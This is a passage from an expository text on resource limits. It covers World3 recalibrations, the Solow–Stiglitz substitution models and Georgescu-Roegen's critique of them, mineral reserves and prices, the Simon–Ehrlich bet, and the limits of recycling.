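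Warm reran the recalibrated model and found that industrial output should have slumped by 2025 at the latest. It had not. Vehicle production, his measure of industrial output, was close to its 2017 high in 2025, and the world economy as a whole grew by 2.9% that year. He blames pandemic-era data for making the resource estimate too low, and gets the best match with vehicle production by raising it from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes. This puts the peak at roughly the present again. By his account, the peak of industrial output has moved as follows:

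| Version of World3 | Peak with standard resources | Peak with doubled resources |
|---|---|---|
| Original book, 1972 | 2010 | 2025 |
| Technical documentation, mid-1970s | About 2018 | About 2035 |
| 2004 version, as used by Herrington | About 2020 | About 2035 |
| Nebel and colleagues, 2023 | 2023 | |
| Warm, 2026 | About 2025–2026 | |

The first peak date has already passed, and each recalibration since has moved the peak later. Warm's comparison gives little reason to trust the newest date, since he concedes that three different resource estimates match vehicle production about equally well. Nebel and colleagues also warn against relying on the timing of their peak. Their window for a collapse runs until 2030, so a collapse is still possible, but the window has begun without the decline in industry that was supposed to come first.

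### From a good fit to a forecast

Even a perfect match with past data would not show that a collapse is coming, because an explanation without a collapse could fit the same data equally well. In the reservoir example, the town with immediate reports and the town with late reports use exactly the same amount of water for 17 years. Someone who had only those records could not tell which town was about to overshoot.

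World3's runs are hard to tell apart using the data so far, because they share a history and most of their equations. In the 2004 version, they separate clearly only after 2020. Of Herrington's two best-fitting runs, one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. She accepts that a few more years of data could change the ranking, and she leaves open whether a collapse will follow. Even the stabilised run, which avoids decline, is within 20% of the latest data on nearly every variable.

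Comparing the runs only with each other also doesn't show whether any of them fits the data better than a simple extrapolation of past trends. Population, industry and food supply had been rising for decades, so extrapolation might have done as well as any of the four runs. Neither Herrington nor Nebel and colleagues tested this. A model that predicts a sharp turn has to outperform extrapolation before its accuracy during the growth period counts as evidence for the turn.

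Recalibration does not solve the problem either. Nebel and colleagues say that the model's relationships hold only while the variables are rising, because people would reorganise the economy during a collapse. *The Limits to Growth* made the same point about its own graphs in 1972. World3's makers and users therefore trust its famous steep declines less than any other part of its output.

A better test would look for the mechanism that causes the peak. In the standard run, the share of capital devoted to extraction rises before industrial output falls, so a sustained rise in that share would be a warning even while output was growing. In the run with doubled resources, the warning would be pollution that increasingly reduced harvests and shortened lives. Pasqualino and colleagues recalibrated the model in 2015 and found some evidence against that path, because people had invested more in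 pollution control, food productivity and services than they do in that run.

None of this makes overshoot unlikely. Overshoot in the reservoir example requires only growth, a limited flow and a late response, and climate change has all three. But the data comparisons cannot show that the whole world economy behaves like World3, or that its peak is due this decade.

### Newer models

Earth4All, a system dynamics model built for the book's fiftieth anniversary in 2022, divides the world into regions, adds inequality and social tension, and gives more attention to climate change. According to Nebel and colleagues, scenarios in which the main variables fall sharply are no longer its focus. In "Too Little Too Late", climate damage and social tension grow and average wellbeing declines. In "Giant Leap", far-reaching policy changes prevent this. In 2012, Randers had already forecast that world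 consumption and GDP would stagnate around the middle of the century and then decline without a collapse.

Other researchers have turned to smaller models that are easier to analyse. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) notes that World3's 12 main variables and many internal delays make it very difficult to solve analytically, and proposes a model of the kind that biologists use for predators and prey. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) extends another compact model of how societies collapse. Their simplicity makes it easier to see which assumption causes a collapse, but such models leave out much of what determines whether one happens. The model in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, for example, omits trade, substitution, adaptation and technological change driven by the economy itself.

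## Finite resource stocks and the economics of substitution

Economists formally answered World3, a model without prices, in 1974, when Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published papers in a special issue of *The Review of Economic Studies*. Solow had taken up the subject after being "suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth*, as he said in a lecture quoted in *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019), a history of the dispute that followed. The four economists studied an economy that can produce nothing without some finite resource, such as oil, and found that it could still maintain its standard of living forever if machines and better technology can replace enough of the resource.

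### Hotelling's rule

The American economist Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 how fast the price of a finite resource should rise. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel and costs $20 to extract, so that its owner earns a royalty of $50. The owner can sell now and earn 5% interest on the $50, or leave the oil in the ground for a year. If owners expect a royalty below $52.50 next year, they sell more now, and today's price falls. If they expect a higher one, they hold oil back, and today's price rises. The market settles only when

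*p*ₜ₊₁ − *c*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *r*)(*p*ₜ − *c*ₜ),

where *p* is the price, *c* the extraction cost and *r* the interest rate. Hotelling's rule is that the royalty rises at the rate of interest. At 5% it doubles in about 14 years.

The starting price depends on the size of the stock and the cost of substitutes. If a synthetic fuel could replace oil at $120 a barrel, the royalty could never exceed $100, so a royalty of $50 today implies that the oil will run out in about 14 years. If a discovery made the stock last 28 years, today's royalty would have to drop to about $25. Abbot and Malani note that resource prices have been largely flat for decades. Either discoveries and cheaper extraction have offset the rise the rule predicts, or owners do not behave as it assumes.

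In a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, edited by Smith (1979), Stiglitz argued that markets take future demand into account because each owner can sell to a later one, so the needs of distant buyers affect the price today. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen replied in the same book that people plan perhaps thirty years ahead and that unborn generations cannot bid. He compared the market to an auction of the *Mona Lisa* with only two bidders, one of whom hates Renaissance paintings. At 5% interest, a dollar promised in 100 years is worth less than a cent today, so even a perfect chain of owners would save little for people living then.

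### How a finite stock can last forever

Solow assumed that output *Q* depends on capital *K*, the yearly flow of the resource *R* and labour *L* in this way:

*Q* = *K*^*α* *R*^*β* *L*^*γ*, with *α* + *β* + *γ* = 1.

This is the Cobb-Douglas function. In a competitive market, each input's exponent equals its share of income, so *β* = 0.1 means that resource owners receive 10% of income. Output is zero without the resource, but a tiny flow can yield any level of output if there is enough capital. Solow chose the function partly for this reason. If output per unit of the resource had an upper limit, a finite stock could yield only a finite total output, and no level of consumption above zero could last forever.

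Suppose the workforce is constant and people invest exactly what the resource earns, *βQ*, a policy that economists now call Hartwick's rule. Each year they extract just enough of the resource to keep output constant. Capital then grows in a straight line, and the resource flow falls in proportion to *K*^(−*α*/*β*). Adding up that flow from now to eternity gives a finite total only if *α* is greater than *β*, which is Solow's condition. The stock required is

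*S* = *R*₀ × (*K*₀/*Q*) / (*α* − *β*),

where *R*₀ and *K*₀ are the starting values. If *α* is 0.3, *β* is 0.1 and capital is worth three years of output, the stock has to equal 15 years of use at the starting rate.

| Year | Capital | Resource use per year | Output per unit of resource | Stock left (years at the starting rate of use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 30 | 2 | 1/8 | 8 | 3.8 |
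| 60 | 3 | 1/27 | 27 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 4 | 1/64 | 64 | 0.9 |
| 270 | 10 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 0.15 |

Consumption never falls in this example, and the stock never quite runs out. Solow's condition also looks easy to meet, because capital earns far more than natural resources do. Abbot and Malani estimate exponents of about 0.54 for capital other than power and 0.02 for power. But as the last two columns show, people must get a thousand times as much output from each barrel after 270 years, and still more later.

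Solow also assumed that capital does not wear out. If 5% of it wore out each year, replacing it would take 15% of output at the start of the example, 60% by year 90, and all of it once capital had grown to 6.7 times its original size. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) point out that Solow's constant-consumption result fails if capital decays at a constant rate, so consumption could not be sustained forever without technical progress.

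### Technical progress and the drag on growth

Stiglitz added technical progress at a rate *λ* and a population that grows at a rate *n*. In steady growth, capital grows as fast as output. If resource use shrinks at a rate *s*, output per person grows at the rate

[*λ* − *β*(*s* + *n*)] / (1 − *α*).

Use of a finite stock must shrink at some rate, but that rate can be arbitrarily low if initial use is low enough. Output per person can therefore hold steady only if *n* < *λ*/*β* (Stiglitz's condition), where *n* is the rate of population growth, *λ* is the rate of technical progress and *β* is the elasticity of output with respect to resource use. When *β* is 0.1 and population grows by 1% a year, technical progress of just over 0.1% a year is enough. The result also holds when capital depreciates, because with technical progress capital does not have to grow faster than output.

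The same formula gives the drag on growth. A country with a 50-year supply at today's rate of use can make it last forever by using 2% less each year. A 20-year supply requires a cut of 5% a year. With *α* at 0.3, technical progress of 1% a year and a constant population, output would grow by 1.43% a year if resource use stayed level. Shrinking use lowers growth as follows:

| Resource's exponent, *β* | Growth if use falls 2% a year | Growth if use falls 5% a year |
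|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.37% | 1.29% |
| 0.1 | 1.14% | 0.71% |
| 0.3 | 0.57% | −0.71% |

The first row is close to Abbot and Malani's estimate for power and shows a tiny drag, but that number is unreliable for large cuts. With an exponent of 0.02, the formula implies that power use could shrink by 50% a year without any fall in output. After ten years the economy would use less than 1% of today's power. The share of income spent on energy is a reasonable guide to how much output would be lost by using slightly less energy, but a poor one if the economy used hardly any.

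### Whether people would choose to make it last

Solow looked for the highest consumption that every generation could share equally. Dasgupta and Heal instead maximised the sum of wellbeing over time, with the weight on future wellbeing declining each year at the discount rate. Consumption then grows only while the return on capital exceeds the discount rate. The return falls as capital builds up and the resource dwindles. In the Solow example, it starts at 10% and falls to 1% by year 270. With a discount rate of 3% and no technical progress, consumption eventually declines towards zero, although constant consumption would have been possible. Stiglitz found that consumption keeps growing despite discounting if *λ*/*β* exceeds the discount rate.

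In the 1979 chapter, Stiglitz used a similar model to judge whether people were using resources too fast. With a particular measure of wellbeing, the best policy each year is to use a share of the remaining stock equal to the discount rate minus the population growth rate. If this share is 3%, the stock should hold about 33 years' supply at the current rate of use. Stocks of energy materials were larger, so by this standard people were using them too slowly.

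Georgescu-Roegen rejected discounting for humanity as a whole. If three people have six rations and one of them will die each day, he wrote, they should eat three, then two, then one, because fewer will be alive to eat. The example justifies allowing for mortality, but not giving less weight to tomorrow's hunger. He admitted that his position had a difficulty, since spreading a finite stock evenly over infinite time leaves nothing for any year. In practice, he advised minimising future regrets, for instance by burning fossil fuels slowly enough to leave time to find an alternative.

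### The elasticity of substitution

The Cobb-Douglas function builds in one answer to the question of how easily capital can replace a resource. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If the resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to other inputs, firms use about *σ*% less of it relative to those inputs. In the Cobb-Douglas function *σ* is one. A more general function allows any constant value:

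*Q* = [*aX*^*ρ* + *bR*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *X* stands for capital and labour together. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, in units that make *X*, *R* and *Q* all equal to one today. If *σ* is 2, output without the resource is 81% of today's. Exhausting the resource therefore reduces output once, after which growth can resume. Economists call such a resource inessential.

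If *σ* is 0.5, the function becomes *Q* = 1/(0.9/*X* + 0.1/*R*), and output can never exceed ten times the resource flow, however much capital people build. A stock equal to 50 years of today's use could then yield at most 500 years' worth of today's output in total, so consumption would eventually have to fall to zero. The next table shows how much capital and labour it takes to keep output constant as the resource flow shrinks.

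| Resource flow | Other inputs needed if *σ* = 1 | Other inputs needed if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| 1/4 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| 1/8 | 1.26 | 4.50 |
| 1/16 | 1.36 | Impossible |

It would be hard to tell which column an economy was in if it had only halved its resource use. Stiglitz made this point himself in 1979. The very long run depends on the elasticity of substitution when the resource flow is close to zero, and substitution that is easy now may become hard later. It may also become easier, if scarcity pushes firms into a completely different technology.

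Even with an elasticity below one, the limit can be far away. With *b* still at 0.1, the maximum output per unit of the resource is 1.8 times today's level if *σ* is 0.2, ten times if it is 0.5, and 10,000 times if it is 0.8.

Resource-saving progress can remove the limit altogether. If each barrel of oil does 2% more work every year, people can use about 2% less oil every year without reducing output. A stock equal to 50 years of current use is then just enough to keep output constant forever. World output per unit of energy has risen by 1.1–1.2% a year, and at that rate alone, constant output would require a stock equal to 83 to 91 years of current use. For output to grow with the same stock, resource-saving progress must be faster by the rate of growth. This progress can never stop, so the argument again assumes that output per unit of the resource can rise without limit.

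### Georgescu-Roegen's and Daly's objection

Georgescu-Roegen thought that assumption was physically impossible. He called the Solow–Stiglitz result a "conjuring trick" and traced it to a confusion between two kinds of input. Capital and labour are agents that carry out production and remain afterwards, while resources are the material they transform. An oven and a baker cannot replace flour. If a bakery wastes 20% of its flour, better equipment can raise the amount of bread per sack by at most a quarter.

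Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, made the argument famous with the example of baking a cake. He wrote that, with the Solow–Stiglitz function, cooks could make a cake a thousand times bigger from the same ingredients by stirring faster and using larger bowls and ovens. Such a cake would violate the law of conservation of mass, as would the fifty-pound cake made from five pounds of ingredients in Daly's *Ecological Economics and Sustainable Development* (2007).

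Georgescu-Roegen also argued that building ever more capital would exhaust the resource. Couix shows that this does not refute Solow's model. In the model, new machines are part of output, so the resource used to make them is already counted, and the 15-year stock in the example above covers it. But the model treats all output as a single good, so it assumes that making a machine uses no more of the resource than staging a concert of the same price. That assumption is optimistic for an economy that has to build ten times as much equipment.

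The argument about mass holds for cakes, steel and anything else that people value by weight, but it does not show that GDP is limited in the same way, because GDP is a sum of values. Georgescu-Roegen recognised this problem and wrote that services must also need some minimum of matter or energy, but he did not derive that minimum. Couix finds his use of physics inconsistent. In 1975 he relied on the maximum efficiency of heat engines, which does not apply directly to his example of drilling for oil, and in 1979 he wrote about matter and energy without naming a law.

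### The 1997 exchange

Solow and Stiglitz did not answer for nearly twenty years. Georgescu-Roegen died in 1994, and Daly edited an issue of *Ecological Economics* in his memory. Costanza (1997) explains in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* that Daly's own paper was almost a direct challenge to Solow and Stiglitz, and so a good opportunity for them to respond.

In *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, Stiglitz (1997) replied that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years and that nobody takes their infinite horizons literally. Over such a period, he argued, more precise machines can save scarce materials even though the machines themselves use resources. His examples were soda cans, which contained far less aluminium than a few years earlier, and calculators weighing a few ounces, which did the work of heavy machinery. He also insisted that economists measure output by the value of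 its services, not in physical units.

In 1979 Stiglitz had already written that he was concerned with the more immediate future and not with long-run problems arising from thermodynamics, and Georgescu-Roegen attacked him for it at the time. Several ecological economists were therefore unfair to him when they later dismissed his 50-to-60-year horizon as an excuse invented for the occasion. But the shorter horizon does weaken the original claim, because a model that is valid for 60 years cannot show that consumption will last forever. In the Solow example, 60 years require a 27-fold rise in output per unit of the resource, which is hard but finite.

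Solow replied that the law of entropy, by which energy becomes less useful as people use it, was "of no immediate practical importance" for a brief period in a small corner of the universe. Daly answered that it has everyday consequences, since nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice. Daly was right, and Solow had said in 1974 that thermodynamics limits recycling. Solow's better argument was that the essential question is whether renewable resources can replace non-renewable ones. Being unable to reuse coal matters much less if sunlight can replace it.

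The 1974 models contain no renewable resource, though, and Couix regards this mismatch between the economists' arguments and their models as typical. Solow and Stiglitz used "substitution" to cover switching from oil to another fuel, changes in what people buy and better machines, but their equations have only one resource, one product and one kind of capital. Daly proposed to separate what firms can do with existing technology from what new technology might allow. If this distinction is accepted, output per unit of the resource has an upper limit at any given moment. Solow's result then fails because it relies on capital alone, but Stiglitz's could still hold through technical progress.

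Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. In 2009 Solow wrote that it was more realistic to think about the very long run in terms of a "backstop technology", an energy source such as solar or wind power that eventually replaces the finite one. Couix reads this as close to a concession. It also changes the question from how little oil an economy can live on to how much renewable energy it can get.

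Later attempts to build physics into economic models have not ended the dispute. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* (Herbert, Giraud and colleagues, 2023) models an economy that takes in energy and matter and returns waste. If the economy relies entirely on non-renewable resources, activity drops almost to zero in finite time. If it uses renewable ones, the rate at which they regenerate caps output, so growth must fade away in the long run. But Herbert and colleagues define output as "useful work", a physical quantity, so their cap follows from the assumption that Stiglitz rejected. They also quote Solow's remark that the world can in effect get along without natural resources. In his lecture, Solow was describing the case where substitution is very easy, meaning an elasticity above one.

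### Evidence on substitution and resource-saving innovation

Solow and Stiglitz based their optimism partly on 1972 estimates by William Nordhaus and James Tobin, which suggested an elasticity of substitution above one. Stiglitz added that if the elasticity were well below one, a resource's share of national income should rise rapidly as it became scarcer. He saw few dramatic changes of this kind over the previous century. Land's share had once been as high as 50% but had fallen far below that, even though there were many more people per hectare.

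He acknowledged that better technology could have kept the shares down even if substitution was difficult, and that the elasticity might fall as a resource became scarcer. He doubted that the data could ever settle the argument. Georgescu-Roegen thought the data were also biased, because they came from a period of unique mineral abundance. He wrote that someone who observed a person only up to the age of thirty might likewise conclude that the person would never develop hardened arteries. Each man said that the burden of proof lay with the other.

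The best modern evidence distinguishes short-run from long-run substitution. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) found in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* that US data imply a very low short-run elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs. The working-paper version calls it "near Leontief", meaning that the inputs are used in almost fixed proportions. For example, a factory with a given set of machines needs a given amount of power. If energy makes up 5% of costs and its price doubles, its share rises to nearly 10% under fixed proportions, but stays at 5% with an elasticity of one.

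Over longer periods, high prices lead firms to change their technology. Hassler and colleagues estimate that American firms began to improve their energy-saving technology much faster after the oil shocks of the 1970s. They call this directed technical change, because firms direct their research towards saving whichever input has become expensive. As energy use per unit of output falls, so does energy's share of costs, and firms shift their research back to saving labour and capital. The stable shares that Stiglitz took as a sign of easy substitution can therefore arise even when short-run substitution is almost impossible.

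To estimate roughly how this affects growth, suppose energy is 10% of costs. Saving 1% of energy is then worth a ninth as much to firms as saving 1% of all other inputs, so they will pursue energy-saving research until one more percentage point of energy savings means giving up a ninth of a point of other progress. If that trade-off stays constant and capital's exponent among the other inputs is 0.3, a 2% yearly fall in energy use lowers long-run growth by 0.27 percentage points, close to the 0.29 given by the Cobb-Douglas formula with an exponent of 0.1. Innovation can thus make an economy that uses inputs in fixed proportions behave over decades almost as Stiglitz assumed.

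Hassler and colleagues extended the approach to the world economy in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021). Substitutability is again low in the short run and much higher in the long run, and the model produces fairly stable cost shares and very volatile prices. Resource use rises for a long time in the model because an economy with little capital has little use for the resource. This fits history better than the Solow example, in which use falls from the start.

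There are two reasons for caution about this evidence. First, when inputs are used in fixed proportions in the short run, researchers measure energy-saving technology largely by output per unit of energy. A country that moves from steel to software, or imports its steel, will then appear to have improved its technology even if it hasn't. Second, researchers estimated the trade-off between kinds of research from decades when energy was mostly plentiful. The trade-off might become much worse as energy use per unit of output approached a physical minimum, if there is one.

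Abbot and Malani see a similar flexibility in materials. Since 1960, aluminium use has grown by 4.6% a year and tin use by 0.8%, so the mix of inputs has changed a great deal. They interpret this as a sign that people can move away from whatever runs short. But use of all 18 inputs in their data grew over the period, though land use grew by only 0.07% a year. The growth models depend on output holding up while use of a resource shrinks every year, and these data contain no example of that.

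### Weak and strong sustainability

By the 1990s the dispute had become one between two definitions of sustainability. Under weak sustainability, a generation may use up natural resources if it leaves enough machines, skills and knowledge in their place. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues call what it passes on a "productive base", made up of manufactured, human and natural capital, plus knowledge and institutions. Under strong sustainability, which Daly championed, people must also preserve particular parts of nature because nothing else can replace them.

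Suppose a country extracts oil worth $10 billion and spends the money on schools and railways. Under the weak rule, it has met its obligations if the schools and railways are worth at least as much as the oil. Daly would ask whether it had also invested enough in renewable energy to replace the oil when it runs out. A country that cleared its forests to pay for the same schools would fail his test, although it could still pass the weak one.

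Most economists hold positions in between. Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, discusses a scale that runs from Solow and Martin Weitzman at one end to "entropy pessimists" such as Georgescu-Roegen and Daly at the other. The scope for substitution can also differ between resources. Couix notes that weak sustainability extended the idea of substitution from fuels and minerals to natural capital as a whole, including ecosystems and a stable climate. Evidence that firms learned to save oil after 1973 does little to show whether anything can replace these.

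With an elasticity of 0.5, the weak rule works well at first. When the resource flow halves, 13% more of the other inputs is enough to keep output constant. After the third halving, it takes 4.5 times their original amount, and after the fourth, no amount is enough. A correct price would give plenty of warning, since by the third halving the resource would be about 1,300 times as expensive relative to the other inputs as at the start. That warning could appear in the oil market, but there is no market where it could appear for a stable climate or wild pollinators.

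## Minerals: reserves, prices and the limits of recycling

Solow and Stiglitz assumed a known stock of the resource, but nobody knows how much copper or lithium people will eventually be able to mine. The most widely quoted figures are for reserves, which the United States Geological Survey (USGS) defines as the part of a known deposit that companies could extract profitably at the time of the estimate. Resources also include deposits that may become profitable later and deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found. Ordinary rock contains every metal too, but at concentrations too low to count as reserves or resources.

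Reserves are like a mining company's inventory. Drilling is expensive, so a company that already has decades of ore has little reason to confirm more. A higher price or a cheaper process can also turn resources into reserves without any new discovery. Reserves therefore grow whenever additions exceed the amount mined, even though the crust contains less metal every year.

In 1970 the world had copper reserves of about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since extracted about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves now stand at 980 million. Additions must therefore have totalled 1,412 million tonnes (980 − 280 + 712), or about two tonnes for every tonne mined. Lithium reserves are growing much faster. The US Geological Survey's estimate rose from 30 million tonnes (USGS 2025) to 37 million a year later (Jaskula 2026, *Lithium*). Counting the reserves that replaced what was mined, additions came to 7.3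 million tonnes, about 25 times the year's output.

| | Reserves (million tonnes) | Resources (million tonnes) | Mine output per year (million tonnes) | Years of reserves at that output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 1970 | 280 | 1,600 | About 6 | 47 |
| Copper, 2025 | 980 | 5,000 | 23 | 43 |
| Lithium, 2024 | 30 | 115 | 0.22 | 135 |
| Lithium, 2025 | 37 | 150 | 0.29 | 128 |

*The copper resources include undiscovered deposits, and the lithium resources do not. The 2025 copper figure for resources dates from a 2015 assessment.*

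Copper reserves have stayed at a little over 40 years' supply since 1970, even though output has nearly quadrupled. If no reserves had been added, those of 1970 would have run out long ago.

The lithium market shows how reserves grow. The price of lithium carbonate rose from $11,700 a tonne in 2021 to $63,700 in 2022, and companies opened mines and explored widely. Output grew by 31% in 2025 alone, and the average price that year had fallen to $9,000.

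Some of the growth in reserves may come from how the figures are compiled. The USGS collects them from companies and governments without measuring deposits itself, and it carries some national estimates forward for years. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts Australia's copper reserves at 100 million tonnes, of which only 27 million meet the stricter code that mining companies there use.

Additions to reserves cannot continue forever. At today's output, copper resources of 5 billion tonnes would last 217 years. If output kept growing by 2.4% a year, as it has since 1970, they would last about 76 years. But the estimate of resources has tripled since 1970, so this figure, like the earlier one, is not a forecast of when copper will run out.

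Halloy and colleagues report that copper output could peak in 30 to 50 years. Such projections usually assume that output follows a bell-shaped curve and peaks when miners have extracted half of the total, so the predicted peak depends on the assumed total. People have mined about 0.8 billion tonnes of copper so far. The peak is about ten years away if the total includes only deposits identified by 2015, but nearly 50 years away if it also includes undiscovered deposits, even with growth of 2.4% a year. Slower growth would delay it further.

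The world could run short of mines much sooner than it runs short of ore. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that existing and announced mines would supply about 25% less copper than the world needs in 2035. The gap was about 30% in the previous edition and narrowed because companies had announced more projects.

### Real commodity prices

If depletion were outpacing discovery and better technology, minerals should become more expensive relative to other goods. *From boom to bust* (Jacks, 2024) tracks the inflation-adjusted prices of 42 commodities, including crops as well as minerals. Its index rose by 41% between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28% a year. All of the increase came after 1950, with prices rising by 47% between then and 2023. The index weights commodities by the value of their production in 1975, soon after the first oil shock, so oil probably has a large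 influence on it.

Metals alone show even less of a trend. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that the prices of five industrial metals are close to their 1900 levels, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year. The article also cites a study going back to 1840 that found essentially no trend in mineral prices.

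At an interest rate of 3%, Hotelling's rule implies that royalties should have grown about 38-fold between 1900 and 2023. Recorded prices show no comparable rise, although they are an imperfect test because they also include extraction costs. There is also little evidence in the record for the mechanism behind World3's standard run, in which extraction takes an ever larger share of the economy's capital. Better methods have so far roughly offset poorer ores. However, prices leave out the damage that mining does to rivers and forests.

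Mineral prices over short periods are a poor guide to their long-run trend. *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks 2019) describes long price cycles with shorter booms and busts within them. The most recent long cycle began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was near its trough in 2023.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, to bet on resource prices. Ehrlich chose a notional $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket had risen by September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay if it had fallen. All five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

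That payment implies a 58% fall in the basket's price. Pooley and Tupy (2020) put the fall at 36% in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined*, probably because they used average prices for the year instead of September prices. Simon won either way, but researchers who replayed the bet over other periods disagree about whether he was lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) found in *Luck or Skill?* that Ehrlich would have won most of the time.

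| Replay of the bet | Periods | Share won by Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | All 98 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2007 | 39% |
| Kiel and colleagues | All 83 periods of 25 years | 41% |
| Our World in Data | Each decade since 1900, with each metal scored separately | About half |
| Pooley and Tupy | 1900 to 2019, without war years | 70% |

The rules explain much of the disagreement. With equal sums on each metal, volatile prices favour Ehrlich, because a price can triple but cannot fall by more than 100%. If one metal triples and the other four each lose 40%, the basket gains 8% and Ehrlich wins, although Simon was right about four metals out of five. Scoring each metal separately removes this advantage. Leaving out war years helps Simon if wars push up metal prices. The 98 periods overlap, so they contain only about ten independent decades, too few to distinguish 39% from an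 even chance.

The end date also affects who wins the bet. Kirchner calculates in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start.

Pooley and Tupy also calculate a "time price", the hours of work needed to buy the basket, and find that it fell by 87% over 119 years. Since inflation-adjusted prices barely changed, most of that fall reflects higher wages. The fall shows that metals became more affordable, but not that extracting them became easier relative to making other goods.

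### Nordhaus's estimate of the drag on growth

In 1992 Nordhaus estimated how much limited resources would slow growth in output per person. His method was close to the growth formula that Stiglitz had used. Compare an economy in which land and resource use grow as fast as the population with one in which land is fixed and resource use shrinks at the rate *s*. If population grows at the rate *n*, and *α*, *β* and *τ* are the exponents of capital, resources and land, growth in the second economy is slower by

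[*β*(*s* + *n*) + *τn*] / (1 − *α*).

With values of 0.2 for capital and 0.1 each for resources and land, population growth of 1% a year and resource use falling by 0.5% a year, the drag is 0.31 percentage points. Nordhaus's more detailed calculation gave about 0.24. Land accounted for roughly a quarter of this and energy for most of the rest, so other minerals contributed only a few hundredths of a point. A drag of 0.24 points would not end growth, but over a century it would leave output per person 21% lower than it would otherwise be.

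Most of the drag in the formula comes from population growth, which leaves more people sharing the same land and a shrinking supply of resources. With a constant population, the drag falls from 0.31 points to 0.06. Like Stiglitz's formula, this one is unreliable for very large cuts in resource use.

### Total material extraction

Scarcity of particular metals is a separate issue from the total weight of materials people extract. The UN International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* estimates that extraction has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion tonnes now. This total covers crops, timber, fossil fuels, metal ores, and minerals such as sand and gravel.

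On current trends, the panel projects that extraction will rise 60% from its 2020 level by 2060. *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts the 2060 total at around 160 billion tonnes. The projected rise implies growth of about 1.2% a year, half the historical rate. With far-reaching changes in housing, transport, food and energy, extraction would instead peak by 2040 and be 20% above its 2020 level in 2060. The panel describes this as cutting the projected growth by a third, but going from 60% to 20% is a cut of two thirds.

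These totals are useful as a rough guide to environmental pressure. The panel attributes more than 60% of greenhouse gas emissions to extracting and processing materials, and 90% of land-related biodiversity loss and water stress to crops, timber and other biomass. The totals do not measure depletion, because a tonne of gravel counts as much as a tonne of copper ore.

### What recycling can achieve

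Recycling lets people use the same tonne of metal several times. If they recover a share *r* of it each time a product wears out, a newly mined tonne provides one tonne of products at first, then *r*, then *r*², and so on. In total it provides

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

Recovering 50% of a metal after each use doubles the total use from a given stock, recovering 90% multiplies it by ten, and recovering 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The last few percentage points therefore matter most, but they are hard to reach because some metal is lost at each step of recycling. If people collect 90% of old products, separate 90% of the metal in them and refine 90% of that, they recover only 73%.

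Growth weakens recycling further, because today's scrap comes from the smaller economy of the past. If demand grows at the rate *g* and products last *L* years, recycled material meets a share *r*e^(−*gL*) of demand. With 90% recovery and products that last 30 years, the results are:

| Growth in demand per year | Share of demand met by recycling | Total use per tonne mined |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10 tonnes |
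| 1% | 67% | 3.0 tonnes |
| 2% | 49% | 2.0 tonnes |
| 3% | 37% | 1.6 tonnes |

If demand for a mineral grows by 3% a year, recycling all the material in discarded products would meet only 41% of demand. Recovering 90% of it would reduce mining by 37%, but if mining kept growing by 3% a year, this would delay the exhaustion of a deposit by at most 15 years. If demand stopped growing, the same recovery rate would allow mining to fall by 90% once the products made in the last years of growth had worn out.

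This problem is especially severe for lithium because the IEA expects demand to more than triple by 2040. If batteries last 15 years, recycling 90% of the lithium in today's batteries would meet less than 30% of demand in 2040. Collection is also far from complete. UNITAR (2026), the United Nations' training and research institute, found no record of proper treatment for 43% of the batteries discarded in 2024.

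Halloy and colleagues cite figures showing that recycled material makes up 24% of the metals used in the European Union each year and 12% of all materials. These are shares of supply, not the share of scrap that is recycled, so they are low partly because demand has grown. In the United States, scrap provides about 30% of the copper supply, but most of it is offcuts from factories. Copper from discarded products came to 160,000 tonnes in 2025, about 7% of consumption.

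### Georgescu-Roegen's "fourth law" and Ayres's reply

Even an economy that has stopped growing loses metal over time. If products lasted 30 years, 90% of their metal were recovered each time and nothing were mined, half of the metal would be gone after about 200 years. In the 1970s Georgescu-Roegen attributed such losses to a proposed "fourth law" of thermodynamics, according to which a system that receives energy but no new matter cannot keep doing work at a constant rate forever, because some of its matter always disperses beyond recovery. People can melt down an old coin, for example, but cannot gather the copper that has rubbed off it in thousands of pockets.

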